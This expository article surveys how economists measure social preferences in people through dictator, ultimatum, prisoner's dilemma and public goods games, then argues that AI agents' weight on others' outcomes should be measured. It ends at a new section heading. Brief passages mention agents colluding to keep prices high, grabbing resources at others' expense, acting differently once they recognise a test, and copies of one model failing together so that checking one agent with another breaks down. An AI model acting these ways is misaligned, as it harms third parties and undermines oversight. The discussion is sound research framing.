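# The social preferences of artificial agents, why they matter for cooperation and how they can be measured

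## Social preferences and how they are measured in people

A social preference is the value an agent places on what others receive, or on how outcomes are distributed, for its own sake. Someone who would pay a little to make a stranger better off, or worse off, has a social preference. Economists and psychologists have spent decades measuring these preferences in people, mostly through small games played for money, because laboratory experiments kept contradicting a standard assumption of economic models, that everybody pursues only their own material gain. Researchers have since given the same kinds of task to language models, for example in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026).

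The words "for its own sake" in the definition distinguish a social preference from a kind act, a strategy or a norm. A kind act is something a person does, and it can have different motives. For example, a shopkeeper who runs after a customer to return a forgotten wallet may care about the customer, or may want the customer to come back. A strategy is a plan for getting what one wants, given what others will probably do, and a wholly selfish person can have a cooperative one. A norm is a rule that members of a group expect each other to follow. People follow norms out of conviction, but also out of habit or fear of disapproval, which is why someone may tip in a restaurant she will never visit again and resent doing it. A social preference is a weight in the agent's ranking of outcomes, and it can motivate behaviour of this kind. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from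 choices. Economists call a preference inferred in this way a revealed preference.

### Four games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who must accept the division. A selfish dictator would keep everything. Because the recipient cannot respond and the two never meet again, a gift is hard to explain as strategy. Yet Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, found that 64 percent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum.

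The influence of norms is harder to exclude from these measurements. Giving falls by about half when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found the results robust, with the important exception that dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. Part of that drop could come from people who wanted to take all along but couldn't. But someone who gives two units out of concern for the recipient should still give two when taking is possible. If people who gave two units also give less once they can take, some of their original giving was a response to what the situation seemed to call for.

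In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, collected results from several countries and found that about 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent. Roughly the same pattern held even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income for the participants.

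A rejection in this game is informative because the responder gives up money to leave the proposer with less, but it does not show whether she dislikes being behind or wants to punish a stingy offer. Offers are even more ambiguous, because a proposer may be generous or may just fear a rejection. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found an average offer of 40 percent, well above the average dictator's gift. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the fear of rejection contributes.

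In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A mixed-motive interaction is a situation in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

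A player who understands a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and still cooperates has given up money. Defection is harder to interpret, because the player may be selfish, or may care a good deal about others but expect this particular partner to defect. If the game is repeated, cooperation becomes ambiguous too, since a selfish player has a reason to cooperate now so that the partner will cooperate later. A selfish player who moves first has a similar reason to cooperate if the other player sees the move before replying.

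The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Suppose four people hold 10 units each, and every unit that anyone pays into a common pot returns half a unit to each of the four. Contributing a unit therefore costs the contributor half a unit on balance but returns two units to the group. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 25 and the others with 15. The game is good for studying how groups sustain cooperation or lose it. It is less suited to measuring one person's preferences because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, her choice also depends on how she expects others to behave, and here she has to guess the behaviour of more players.

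### Inequity aversion, with numbers

To get from choices to preferences, researchers need a formula that links the two. The best-known one comes from Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, a trait called inequity aversion. For two players:

utility = own payoff − alpha × (amount by which one is behind) − beta × (amount by which one is ahead)

Only one of the penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so beta is no larger than alpha. They also kept beta between 0 and 1. A person with a beta of 1 would throw away a unit just to shrink her lead, which they thought implausible. They set no upper limit on alpha. Fehr and Schmidt thought that some people have an alpha of 4, which means they would give up 1 unit to take 1.25 units from a person ahead of them.

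A dictator with 10 units to divide and a beta of 0.6 prefers an equal split to keeping everything. Keeping everything puts her ahead by 10, so it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 to her, while an equal split is worth 5 because there is no inequality. Each unit she gives lowers her own payoff by 1 but cuts her lead by 2, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her, so she gives until the two are level. She stops there because giving more would leave her both poorer and behind. For a dictator with a beta of 0.4, the same cut in the lead is worth only 0.8, so he gives nothing. Keeping everything is worth 6 to him, and an equal split is worth 5. At a beta of exactly 0.5, a dictator is indifferent between the two. An equal split therefore shows only that beta is at least 0.5, since dictators with betas of 0.55 and 0.95 would both choose it.

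Now take a responder with an alpha of 1. If the proposer offers her 3 of the 10 units, she will be behind by 4, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and rejecting is worth 0. She rejects. If the offer is 4, she is behind by 2, accepting is worth 2, and she takes it. She breaks even at 3.33. In general the lowest acceptable share is alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha), which rises with alpha and never quite reaches one half. Fehr and Schmidt used the record of ultimatum experiments to guess how alpha varies across people:

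| Alpha | Assumed share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 |

A proposer who knows these shares and cares only about his own earnings should offer a third of the money. Nine responders in ten will accept, so he expects 0.9 × 6.67 = 6.00 units. Raising the offer to 4.44 makes acceptance certain but leaves him 5.56, and cutting it to 2.50 lowers his expected earnings to 4.50. An offer of a third is therefore no evidence of generosity. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the remaining 40 percent.

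The formula also shows why a choice in the prisoner's dilemma is ambiguous. Suppose a player has an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, so she prefers to cooperate. If her partner defects, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −5. She therefore cooperates only if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. At 80 percent she defects, and an observer who sees only her choice cannot tell her from a selfish player.

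Groups show the same thing on a larger scale. Across the public goods experiments that Fehr and Schmidt gathered, with 1,042 participants, 73 percent contributed nothing in the final round, but this does not show that nearly three quarters of people are selfish. When Fehr and Gächter (1996) let participants pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions, roughly 80 percent contributed everything in the final round. The same people had mostly free-ridden when they could not punish. Under the model, a single player whose beta is too low to make contributing worthwhile can end cooperation in a group of four, because the others would rather stop contributing than earn less than that player. If each unit contributed returns half a unit to each player, the critical beta is 0.5, and only 2.56 percent of randomly drawn groups (0.4 to the fourth power) would have four members above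 it. Once punishment is possible, the same dislike of being behind supports cooperation, because players with a high alpha are willing to pay to cut a free rider's lead, and the threat keeps the selfish players contributing.

The formula accounts for a wide range of results with only two parameters. But Fehr and Schmidt called their comparison across games "rather crude", and they pointed out that the formula wrongly implies that a dictator gives either nothing or exactly half. In the experiment of Forsythe and colleagues (1994), about 60 percent of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster as the lead widens, which makes intermediate gifts sensible but the formula less simple. They also left open why anyone has a positive alpha. It could reflect a dislike of inequality as such or a wish to get back at people who mean badly.

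### Total payoff, the worst off, and other people's conduct

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, suspected that the standard games had made inequality aversion look better supported than it was. In an ultimatum game, the responder can hurt the other player only by reducing inequality, and has reason to do so only after an unfriendly offer. They ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, choosing payoffs so that different motives would lead to different choices.

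Their model gives the other player's payoff a weight and one's own payoff the rest:

utility = (1 − weight) × own payoff + weight × other's payoff

The weight a chooser puts on the other person's payoff can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind. Under inequity aversion, the weight is beta when she is ahead and minus alpha when she is behind, so she wants a richer person to have less. Charness and Rabin proposed that for many people both weights are positive and the weight is larger when they are ahead. We would expect this of someone who cares about the total payoff, and so values the other's money whether she is ahead or behind, but who also cares about whoever has least.

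Several of their games are simple dictator choices. In one, the chooser could take 400 for each player, or 375 for herself and 750 for the other. About half the choosers picked the unequal option, which no inequity-averse person would do, because it costs her money and puts her behind. In another, the chooser could accept 200 while the other player got 800, or reduce both to nothing. Given the distribution of alpha in the table above, 70 percent of people should have destroyed the money, but none of the 36 choosers did. Inequity aversion did show up when it cost the chooser nothing. When she got 400 either way and the other player could get 400 or 750, nearly a third of choosers gave the other player 400.

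Charness and Rabin found that 97 percent of the 232 choices in their two-player dictator games were consistent with a concern for total payoff and the worst-off player, 75 percent with inequity aversion and 68 percent with self-interest. The first model, which they prefer, permits more choices than the other two, so the raw percentages favour it somewhat. When they scored each model only on choices where it allowed a single answer, theirs was correct 87 percent of the time and inequity aversion 46 percent. They conceded that these scores depend on which games are included, and they did not claim to have disproved inequity aversion.

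Their distributional model cannot explain why people reject ultimatum offers, so they added a term for reciprocity, which lowers the weight on the other player's payoff if he has behaved badly. The effect can be large. In the earlier choice between 400 each and a sacrifice of 25 units that gives the other player 750, about half of choosers made the sacrifice when the other player had made no prior move. When he had first turned down a safe 550 for each of them, apparently in the hope of getting the 750, the share fell to 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley. The weight a person puts on someone else's outcome therefore depends partly on how that someone has behaved, and a single number for "how much she cares about others" averages over people she would treat quite differently.

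### One angle for a whole person

Psychologists have nonetheless found a single number useful. Social value orientation is an angle that summarises how a person trades her own payoff against another's, and the common way to measure it now is the slider measure that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced. It is an example of an elicitation task, a one-shot choice designed to isolate one preference. The participant sees six ranges of possible allocations and marks her favourite point on each. One range runs from 100 for herself and 50 for the other person to the reverse, and another fixes her own payoff at 85 while the other's varies from 15 to 85. The researcher averages what she gave herself and what she gave the other across the six items, and computes

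angle = arctan ((average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50))

A person who always maximises her own payoff averages 92.5 for herself, and the other person's average depends on what she chooses in the item where her own payoff is fixed. If she gives the other person the full 85 there, her angle is 7.82 degrees, and if she gives only 15, it is −7.82. Murphy and colleagues class scores from −12.04 to 22.45 degrees as individualistic, scores from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, anything higher as altruistic and anything lower as competitive. The most common single score in their sample of 56 people was 7.82, the score of people who maximise their own payoff and give the other person as much as possible when their own payoff is unaffected. Averaged over the slider and two older measures, about 59 percent of participants were classed as prosocial and 35 percent as individualistic.

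The angle does not reliably separate people who prefer equal payoffs from people who prefer the highest total, a distinction that mattered to Charness and Rabin. A participant who makes payoffs as equal as possible scores 37.48 degrees, and one who maximises the total can score anywhere from 37.09 to 52.91. Murphy and colleagues therefore add nine items in which the most equal allocation and the one with the highest total lie at different points on the line.

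### Whether giving is consistent

All these formulas assume that a person has a ranking of outcomes. Andreoni and Miller tested this assumption in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), using the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They gave dictators a series of menus that varied the price of giving, so each unit a dictator gave up could provide the recipient with more or less than one unit. The axiom rules out contradictions between choices. If a person picks division A when B was available, she must not pick B from another menu where A was available with money to spare. The same must hold for longer chains of choices.

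In a made-up example of a violation, a dictator first divides 12 units, and the recipient gets 1 unit for each one she gives. She keeps 2 and gives 10. She then divides 8 units, and the recipient gets 2 for each one she gives. She keeps 7 and gives 1, so the recipient gets 2. In the first choice, she could have had 7 for herself and 2 for the recipient with 3 units left over, but she chose 2 and 10. In the second, she could have had 2 and 10 using only 7 of her 8 units, but she chose 7 and 2. No stable ranking of the two divisions, whether generous or selfish, can produce both choices.

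Most of Andreoni and Miller's participants passed. A utility function over the two payoffs could account for each person's giving, just as one can account for spending on other goods. The function differed from person to person, and as Charness and Rabin note, many participants gave money to people who were already getting more than they were. Passing shows only that a person's choices are consistent, and a perfectly selfish person passes too. But if participants had failed, there would have been no alpha, beta or angle to estimate.

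### Why researchers trust these instruments

In these experiments, people's choices can affect how much money they receive. Charness and Rabin's participants knew that one or two of their decisions, drawn at random, would determine their pay, which averaged about $9 in Barcelona and $16 in Berkeley. Murphy and colleagues paid only participants drawn by lottery, who earned 81.70 Swiss francs on average. Stakes of this size seem to affect the results. When Charness and Rabin asked Barcelona students what they would do in hypothetical games, some of the answers suggested a stronger aversion to differences in payoffs than participants showed when real money was at stake.

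The scores are also repeatable. Murphy and colleagues gave 46 people the slider measure twice, a week apart. The two sets of angles correlated at 0.915, and 89 percent of participants stayed in the same category. For an older instrument, the ring measure, the correlation was only 0.599 over two weeks. People can remember their choices for a week, so the slider figure may somewhat overstate the measure's reliability.

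Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, give more general evidence of stability. They fitted a model with separate weights for being ahead and behind, plus terms for reciprocity, and sorted people statistically into types that were not fixed beforehand. They found three stable types. Strongly altruistic people put a large weight on others' payoffs even when behind, moderately altruistic people put a smaller positive weight on them, and behindness-averse people dislike others being ahead but are otherwise selfish. No purely selfish type appeared. This is compatible with 36 percent of dictators giving nothing, because a standard dictator game cannot detect a small concern for others. A person with a beta of 0.25 gives nothing in that game, where each unit she gives up brings the recipient only one, but when ahead she would give up 1 unit for the recipient to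 get 4.

The measures also predict what people do elsewhere, but how well they do so depends on the task. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider measure and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money. The angle correlated with cooperation at 0.239, in line with earlier studies, and accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. This is a small share, but choices in a prisoner's dilemma also depend heavily on what people expect their partner to do, which the slider does not measure. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016) reported more encouraging results from a wider set of games in an earlier version of their paper. Sorting people into the three types substantially improved predictions of their behaviour in additional games, and estimating separate weights for each person added little or nothing.

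## The argument that artificial agents' social preferences need study

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, for example by sending messages, buying things or negotiating with other programs. Most new ones run on language models. Several groups of researchers have argued that the social preferences of such agents need study, and each group stresses a different part of the case. Put together, the argument has five premises:

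1. Agents now make choices that their instructions leave open.
2. Many of these choices are mixed-motive.
3. The outcome then depends on the weight the agent gives to others.
4. Nobody can read that weight off the agent's capability, its instructions or the human data behind it.
5. Researchers can measure it.

Researchers should therefore measure the weight an artificial agent gives to others' outcomes as carefully as they measure human preferences. The argument does not require that the agent feel anything for anyone, because the weight is a number that describes choices, as it is for people.

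### Against the zero-sum picture

Part of the argument began as an objection to how people picture advanced AI. In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics*, Phelps and Russell (2023) objected to a comparison by Max Tegmark. Tegmark had written that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for their habitat and horns, and that a superintelligence could treat people the same way. Phelps and Russell thought the intuition behind such comparisons came from AI's victories at chess and Go. Those games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the better player wins.

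Many real interactions have a different structure. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly removes her steering wheel, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. She wins because she has fewer options, even if he is cleverer. Phelps and Russell pointed out that in games like this, the most ruthless or most intelligent agent does not necessarily win. Since anybody can turn a language model into a goal-directed agent at very little cost, they wanted researchers to test systematically when such agents cooperate.

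This only partly answers Tegmark. Room for mutual gain gives the stronger side a reason to hold back only if the weaker side can help or harm it, and the rhinos could do neither. Once one side has all the power, the interaction is a dictator game, and what the recipient gets depends entirely on the dictator's social preferences. The rhino comparison is therefore a reason to find out what social preferences artificial agents have.

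Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) had earlier made a similar complaint about AI research in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They noted that the field's most famous multi-agent successes came in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where cooperation is impossible. They also found that about 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics.

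The same paper distinguishes two coordination problems. The vertical problem is between a machine and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The horizontal problem is among several principals whose preferences all count. Suppose Ann's agent is haggling with Ben's over a used car. The vertical problem is whether Ann's agent does what Ann would want. The horizontal problem is whether the two sides reach a deal that leaves both better off, or lose it because each holds out for more. Making both agents perfectly obedient solves the vertical problem but not the horizontal one.

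Dafoe and colleagues take agents' preferences as given and leave the task of getting them right to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. But the weight an agent puts on others matters to both alignment and cooperation. Whether Ann's agent puts as much weight on others as Ann would want is a vertical question, about alignment between Ann and her agent, but the answer also affects what Ben gets.

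Building on these concerns, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that others don't want. They complain that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact with each other. Conflict is more likely when agents give little weight to others' outcomes, but giving them more weight can encourage collusion. For example, two sellers' agents that give weight to each other's profits have a reason to keep prices high, at the customers' expense. A high weight is therefore not good in itself, and researchers need to know whose outcomes it applies to.

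### Testing the premises

The easiest premise to grant is that instructions leave choices open. In *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) expected people to become more willing to cede decisions to machines. How much of each decision they cede varies. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) contrast trading algorithms, which rigidly execute a firm's programmed strategy, with agents that receive a high-level goal and decide for themselves how to reach it. Someone who tells an agent to sell her bicycle for a good price has not said how hard to press a buyer who is short of money, or whether to mention the slipping chain. Hammond and colleagues note that vaguer goals and more general agents leave more room for dispositions that the goal does not determine.

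The premise does not hold for agents that all serve a single goal, such as three programs that respectively plan, write and review a piece of software. The programs have no objectives of their own, so Lee and colleagues would not call the group a society, and a social preference would have little effect on how the programs act.

It is also plausible that many of the open choices are mixed-motive, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Hammond and colleagues say that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive, and that agents which serve their users well will reproduce the mixture of shared and conflicting interests found among people. Dafoe and colleagues add a mathematical point about games in which two players have two options each and each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings, or 144 games if those that differ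 only in the labels of the options count as one. The two rankings are exact opposites in six of these games and identical in another six. The other 132 are mixed-motive. This shows that pure conflict is a special case among possible games, but not how often each game occurs in practice.

The premise also depends on how people deploy agents. A chatbot that helps one person write a letter has a mostly cooperative relationship with that person. Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not yet take part in large numbers of mixed-motive interactions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* expects this to change as agents start dealing with many other agents and people instead of one user. It also notes that AI agents mostly do not yet have counterparts to the traits, norms, laws and institutions that limit conflict among people.

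To see how the outcome can depend on the agent's weight on others, take an example from Hammond and colleagues. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Say that each extra reservation is worth 1 unit of convenience to the user and costs the restaurant and other diners 3 units. The numbers are invented. If the agent follows Charness and Rabin's formula, with its user's payoff in the place of its own, a reservation is worth

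(1 − weight) × 1 − weight × 3 = 1 − 4 × weight

An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on others' interests books the table and one with a weight of 0.3 does not, even if they have the same instructions and skill. Rules can also prevent the booking. If restaurants charged 2 units for each cancellation, an agent with no concern for others would not book the table either. The premise matters most where no such rule exists, and a new kind of agent will face many situations without one.

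Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) as evidence that dispositions matter in practice. The experiment placed agents built on three models in a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations built on Claude cooperated around 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. Those built on GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, and those built on Gemini were frequently below 60 percent. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the results don't show that the models differed in how much weight they gave to others' outcomes, because a repeated game also rewards selfish players for cooperating, and the models may have differed in what they expected from each other.

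### Why nobody can infer the weight indirectly

If skill, instructions or training data determined the weight an agent gives to others, nobody would need to measure it separately. Skill does not determine it, because what an agent can do is separate from what it tends to do. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, distinguishes the ability to deceive from the tendency to deceive. Hammond and colleagues point out that the two may still be linked, since an agent can become deceptive only once it can deceive reliably. Knowing how capable an agent is therefore helps us estimate the harm it could do, but not how much weight it gives to the people it could harm.

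Instructions are a better guide, because a developer can tell an agent to be fair, but they may not have the intended effect. Researchers give such instructions in a persona prompt, which tells a language model what kind of agent to be. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) recounts that Horton told versions of GPT-3 to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about themselves. The newer versions' choices changed with the instruction, and the older versions' did not. An instruction to be fair also doesn't specify how much of the user's money the agent should give up for fairness, and most users will never mention fairness at all.

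The average human gift in the dictator game is a useful comparison for a language model but a poor way to predict its choices, even though models learn from what people have written. People differ greatly, and the same body of text contains the words of strong altruists, people who can't stand being behind, and players who keep everything. It also contains common human mistakes. Negotiators often believe that one side must lose what the other gains, and judge what is fair in their own favour, and Hammond and colleagues warn that models may pick up such habits. Developers then train the models further to be helpful and harmless, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expects most of the tendencies of current models to come from this training. According to *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), earlier studies of moral and everyday dilemmas found patterns of value preferences specific to each model,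 although the models' training data overlap heavily.

### Whether researchers can measure it

The hardest premise to establish is that researchers can measure how much weight an agent gives to others' success. An agent that keeps fetching parts for a colleague may give weight to the colleague's success, or its own objective may reward fetching. Watching the same pair for longer does not help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, report that an observer can reliably distinguish the two explanations by placing agents in different groups.

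A simplified example shows why other groups help. Suppose the value of fetching to the agent is r + w × b, where r is its own reward, b is the benefit to the colleague and w is the weight on that benefit. If the agent will give up at most 6 units to fetch for a colleague who gains 10, then r + 10 × w = 6. This equation alone doesn't determine r and w, since r could be 6 and w zero, or r zero and w 0.6. If the agent will give up at most 3 units for another colleague who gains only 4, then r + 4 × w = 3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 6 × w = 3, so w is 0.5 and r is 1.

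The calculation works only if r and w stay the same when the colleague changes. Among people, w often changes too. Charness and Rabin's participants gave much less weight to someone who had just behaved badly. An observer who ignored this would mistake a reaction to the colleague's conduct for a change in the benefit.

Dafoe and colleagues list several other obstacles that apply to people and machines alike. Preferences about broad matters may be too complex for anyone to state in full, and an agent whose interests conflict with the observer's has a reason to misrepresent its preferences. Bertino and colleagues point out that choices also mislead. A person who eats a candy bar today may sincerely want to go to the gym tomorrow, and a system that infers her preferences from the candy bar will help her get more candy. A developer who wants an agent's weight to match its principal's has to decide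 which of the principal's preferences count.

The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that researchers would learn much from more prisoner's dilemma experiments. Such games are far simpler than the situations agents will face, language models' training data probably describes them, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The Foundation wants researchers to break cooperation into properties and assess each with many different tasks. These properties include altruism (benefiting others at a material cost to oneself), spite, and impartiality between partners who differ in irrelevant ways. Economists did something similar with people when they moved from the ultimatum game, in which a large offer can come from generosity or fear of rejection, to tasks that isolate one preference. Later sections consider whether language models' preferences are stable enough for this to work.

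### One model behind many agents

A selfish person is a problem mainly for those who deal with her, but the weight an artificial agent's model places on others' welfare can affect a very large number of people. Hammond and colleagues note that a company can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances. Because only well-funded companies can build the best models, a few similar models are likely to power many agents.

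Suppose that 10,000 people each divide 10 units with a stranger, and that the fair gift is 5. Their errors are independent, average zero, and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2 units. Most of these errors cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √10,000 = 200 units, which is small beside the 50,000 that the strangers should receive. Now suppose that 10,000 copies of one model make the divisions, and that each gives 2 units too little. This error is the same size as a typical person's, but every copy makes it in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of canceling. Together the strangers receive 20,000 units too little, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the total when people make the divisions.

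Agents built on different models lie somewhere in between, and even a modest similarity makes the error much larger than it is for independent people. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error among n agents is

2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The result is 0.02 units per stranger for independent people (ρ = 0) and 2 for exact copies (ρ = 1). With a correlation of only 0.1, it is already 0.63, or about 6,300 units in total, and adding more agents barely reduces the average error. People can share biases too, and those do not cancel either, but copies also lack the variation around the shared part.

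There is good evidence that copies choose alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as to name a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others were rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant of their kind, or for giving a different one. Without either reward, two copies of any of the 16 models were substantially more likely to agree than two people were. When rewarded for matching, copies agreed 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent. When rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time and people 3.5 percent. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement but did not close the gap. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. The questions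 did not involve dividing money, so the results support the claim that copies choose alike but do not show that their social preferences are equally uniform.

Similarity also weakens the safeguard of having one agent check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same inputs, so adding more of them may not make a system more reliable. If a second copy of a model is asked whether a division is fair, it will probably approve the division if it would have made the same one.

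Uniformity can also help cooperation. In the public goods game from the previous section, only 2.56 percent of random groups had four members whose beta was high enough to make contributing worthwhile. If a model's beta came from the same distribution, four copies of it would meet that condition with a probability of 40 percent, the same as for a single person, because either all four would meet it or none would. Since copies make both extremes more likely, it is more useful to find out in advance which one a model will produce.

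Copies can also cooperate without any concern for each other. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. With the payoffs from the previous section, if the two choices match with probability p, cooperating earns 3 × p on average and defecting earns 5 − 4 × p. A wholly selfish agent that reasons this way cooperates when p is above 5/7, about 71 percent. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. But if agents reason this way, a model that cooperates with its copies may still exploit a stranger.

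An artificial agent is also much easier to change than a person. Phelps and Russell stress that an agent's nature depends on the persona and context in its prompt. Two companies can therefore deploy the same model as agents that give different weight to others' interests, so a measurement describes a model together with its prompt. A developer's update can shift that weight in millions of agents at once. This adds to the risk, but it also lets a developer who finds a bias correct it everywhere.

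Measuring single agents, even perfectly, can inform the study of groups but cannot replace it. Lee and colleagues conclude that aligning agents one at a time does not guarantee an aligned population. They cite experiments in which agents that showed no bias individually developed strong collective biases by interacting.

### Does a loyal agent need social preferences?

One objection is that an agent that serves its principal faithfully needs no social preferences of its own, just as a lawyer should argue her client's case and leave fairness to the court. On this view, the agent should give no weight to the interests of anyone except its principal.

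Most people give something to a stranger in the dictator game, so most principals are probably not selfish. An agent that took as much as it could from strangers would be doing what many of its principals would refuse to do themselves. A loyal agent would therefore give strangers' payoffs the same weight its principal does, which may well be above zero. Even if the right weight is zero, somebody still has to check that the agent has it, because a model that developers have trained to be agreeable might give away too much of its principal's money.

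A further reply is that aligning agents with their principals does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge, as Hammond and colleagues stress. Suppose two selfish principals each send an agent into the prisoner's dilemma. Perfectly loyal agents both defect, and each principal gets 1. In Charness and Rabin's formula, an agent that puts a weight above 0.4 on the other side's payoff cooperates whatever the other agent does, so if both principals sent such agents, each would get 3. Selfish principals can therefore gain from agents that are less selfish than they are. But the choice of agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because either principal would get 5 instead of 3 by sending a selfish agent against the other's considerate one.

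The objection does expose a limit of the argument, because an agent that is more generous to strangers than its principal wants is spending the principal's money. The argument supports measuring agents' social preferences, but it does not settle whether to strengthen them.

### Does skill matter more?

Dafoe and colleagues organise most of their research programme around capabilities: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. They have a good case, because much cooperation fails for lack of skill. In one of their examples, two researchers each choose between two problems to work on. One strictly prefers the first. The other is happy with either as long as they work together, but she doesn't know which her colleague prefers, so she may pick the second and both lose. Caring more about him would not help her choose.

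However, skill alone does not ensure cooperation when interests conflict. An agent that understands its partner can find a deal that suits both, or find out how little the partner will accept. An agent that can commit itself can keep a promise or carry out a threat. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones, so how an agent uses its skills matters more as it becomes more skilled.

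Better reasoning can reduce cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both players know which round is last, a player who thinks far enough ahead sees that both players will defect in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Dafoe and colleagues also cite public goods experiments in which people contributed more when they had to decide quickly.

A model's skill affects how its social preferences can be measured. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a language model may cooperate in a test because it has failed to work out how it could gain by defecting. A researcher who mistakes this for concern for others could wrongly expect a more skilled successor to cooperate too. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to assess skill as well as social preferences.

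### Is there anything stable to measure?

The most serious objection is that language models may not give a fixed weight to others' payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes current agents as highly dependent on context and not very goal-directed, and a change in wording can alter what they choose even when the payoffs stay the same. If the weight changes whenever the wording does, a single estimate of it is not very informative.

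Human choices, including those in the dictator game, also depend on context. Economists responded by varying one feature at a time and checking choices for consistency. Researchers can do the same with models more easily, because they can ask the same model the same question thousands of times. The studies that *Growth First, Care Second?* reviews found at least some structure in models' value preferences, which random answers would not have shown.

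If the tests fail, the result still matters to anyone who wants to use the agent. If a company's agent splits a surplus evenly when the prompt mentions a partnership but keeps everything when it mentions a deal, the company needs to know this before the agent starts to negotiate. Describing the agent by its average gift would not help the company.

The objection is stronger against the idea that one careful study could settle the matter. A person's slider score stays nearly the same for at least a week, while a developer can replace a model at any time. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects that researchers can learn little about future agents trained for other purposes from the tendencies of today's models, which are trained mainly to be helpful and harmless. Researchers would therefore have to repeat their measurements for each new model and each important change to its prompt.

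## What language models choose in economic games

Researchers have tested language models in economic games since at least 2023. A program sends the model a description of a game, the model replies with a choice, and the program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, usually with small changes to the description. Nobody pays the model, so the payoffs are only numbers in a text. Newer models have replaced all those in the studies below, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current agents behave.

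### Giving a model a role

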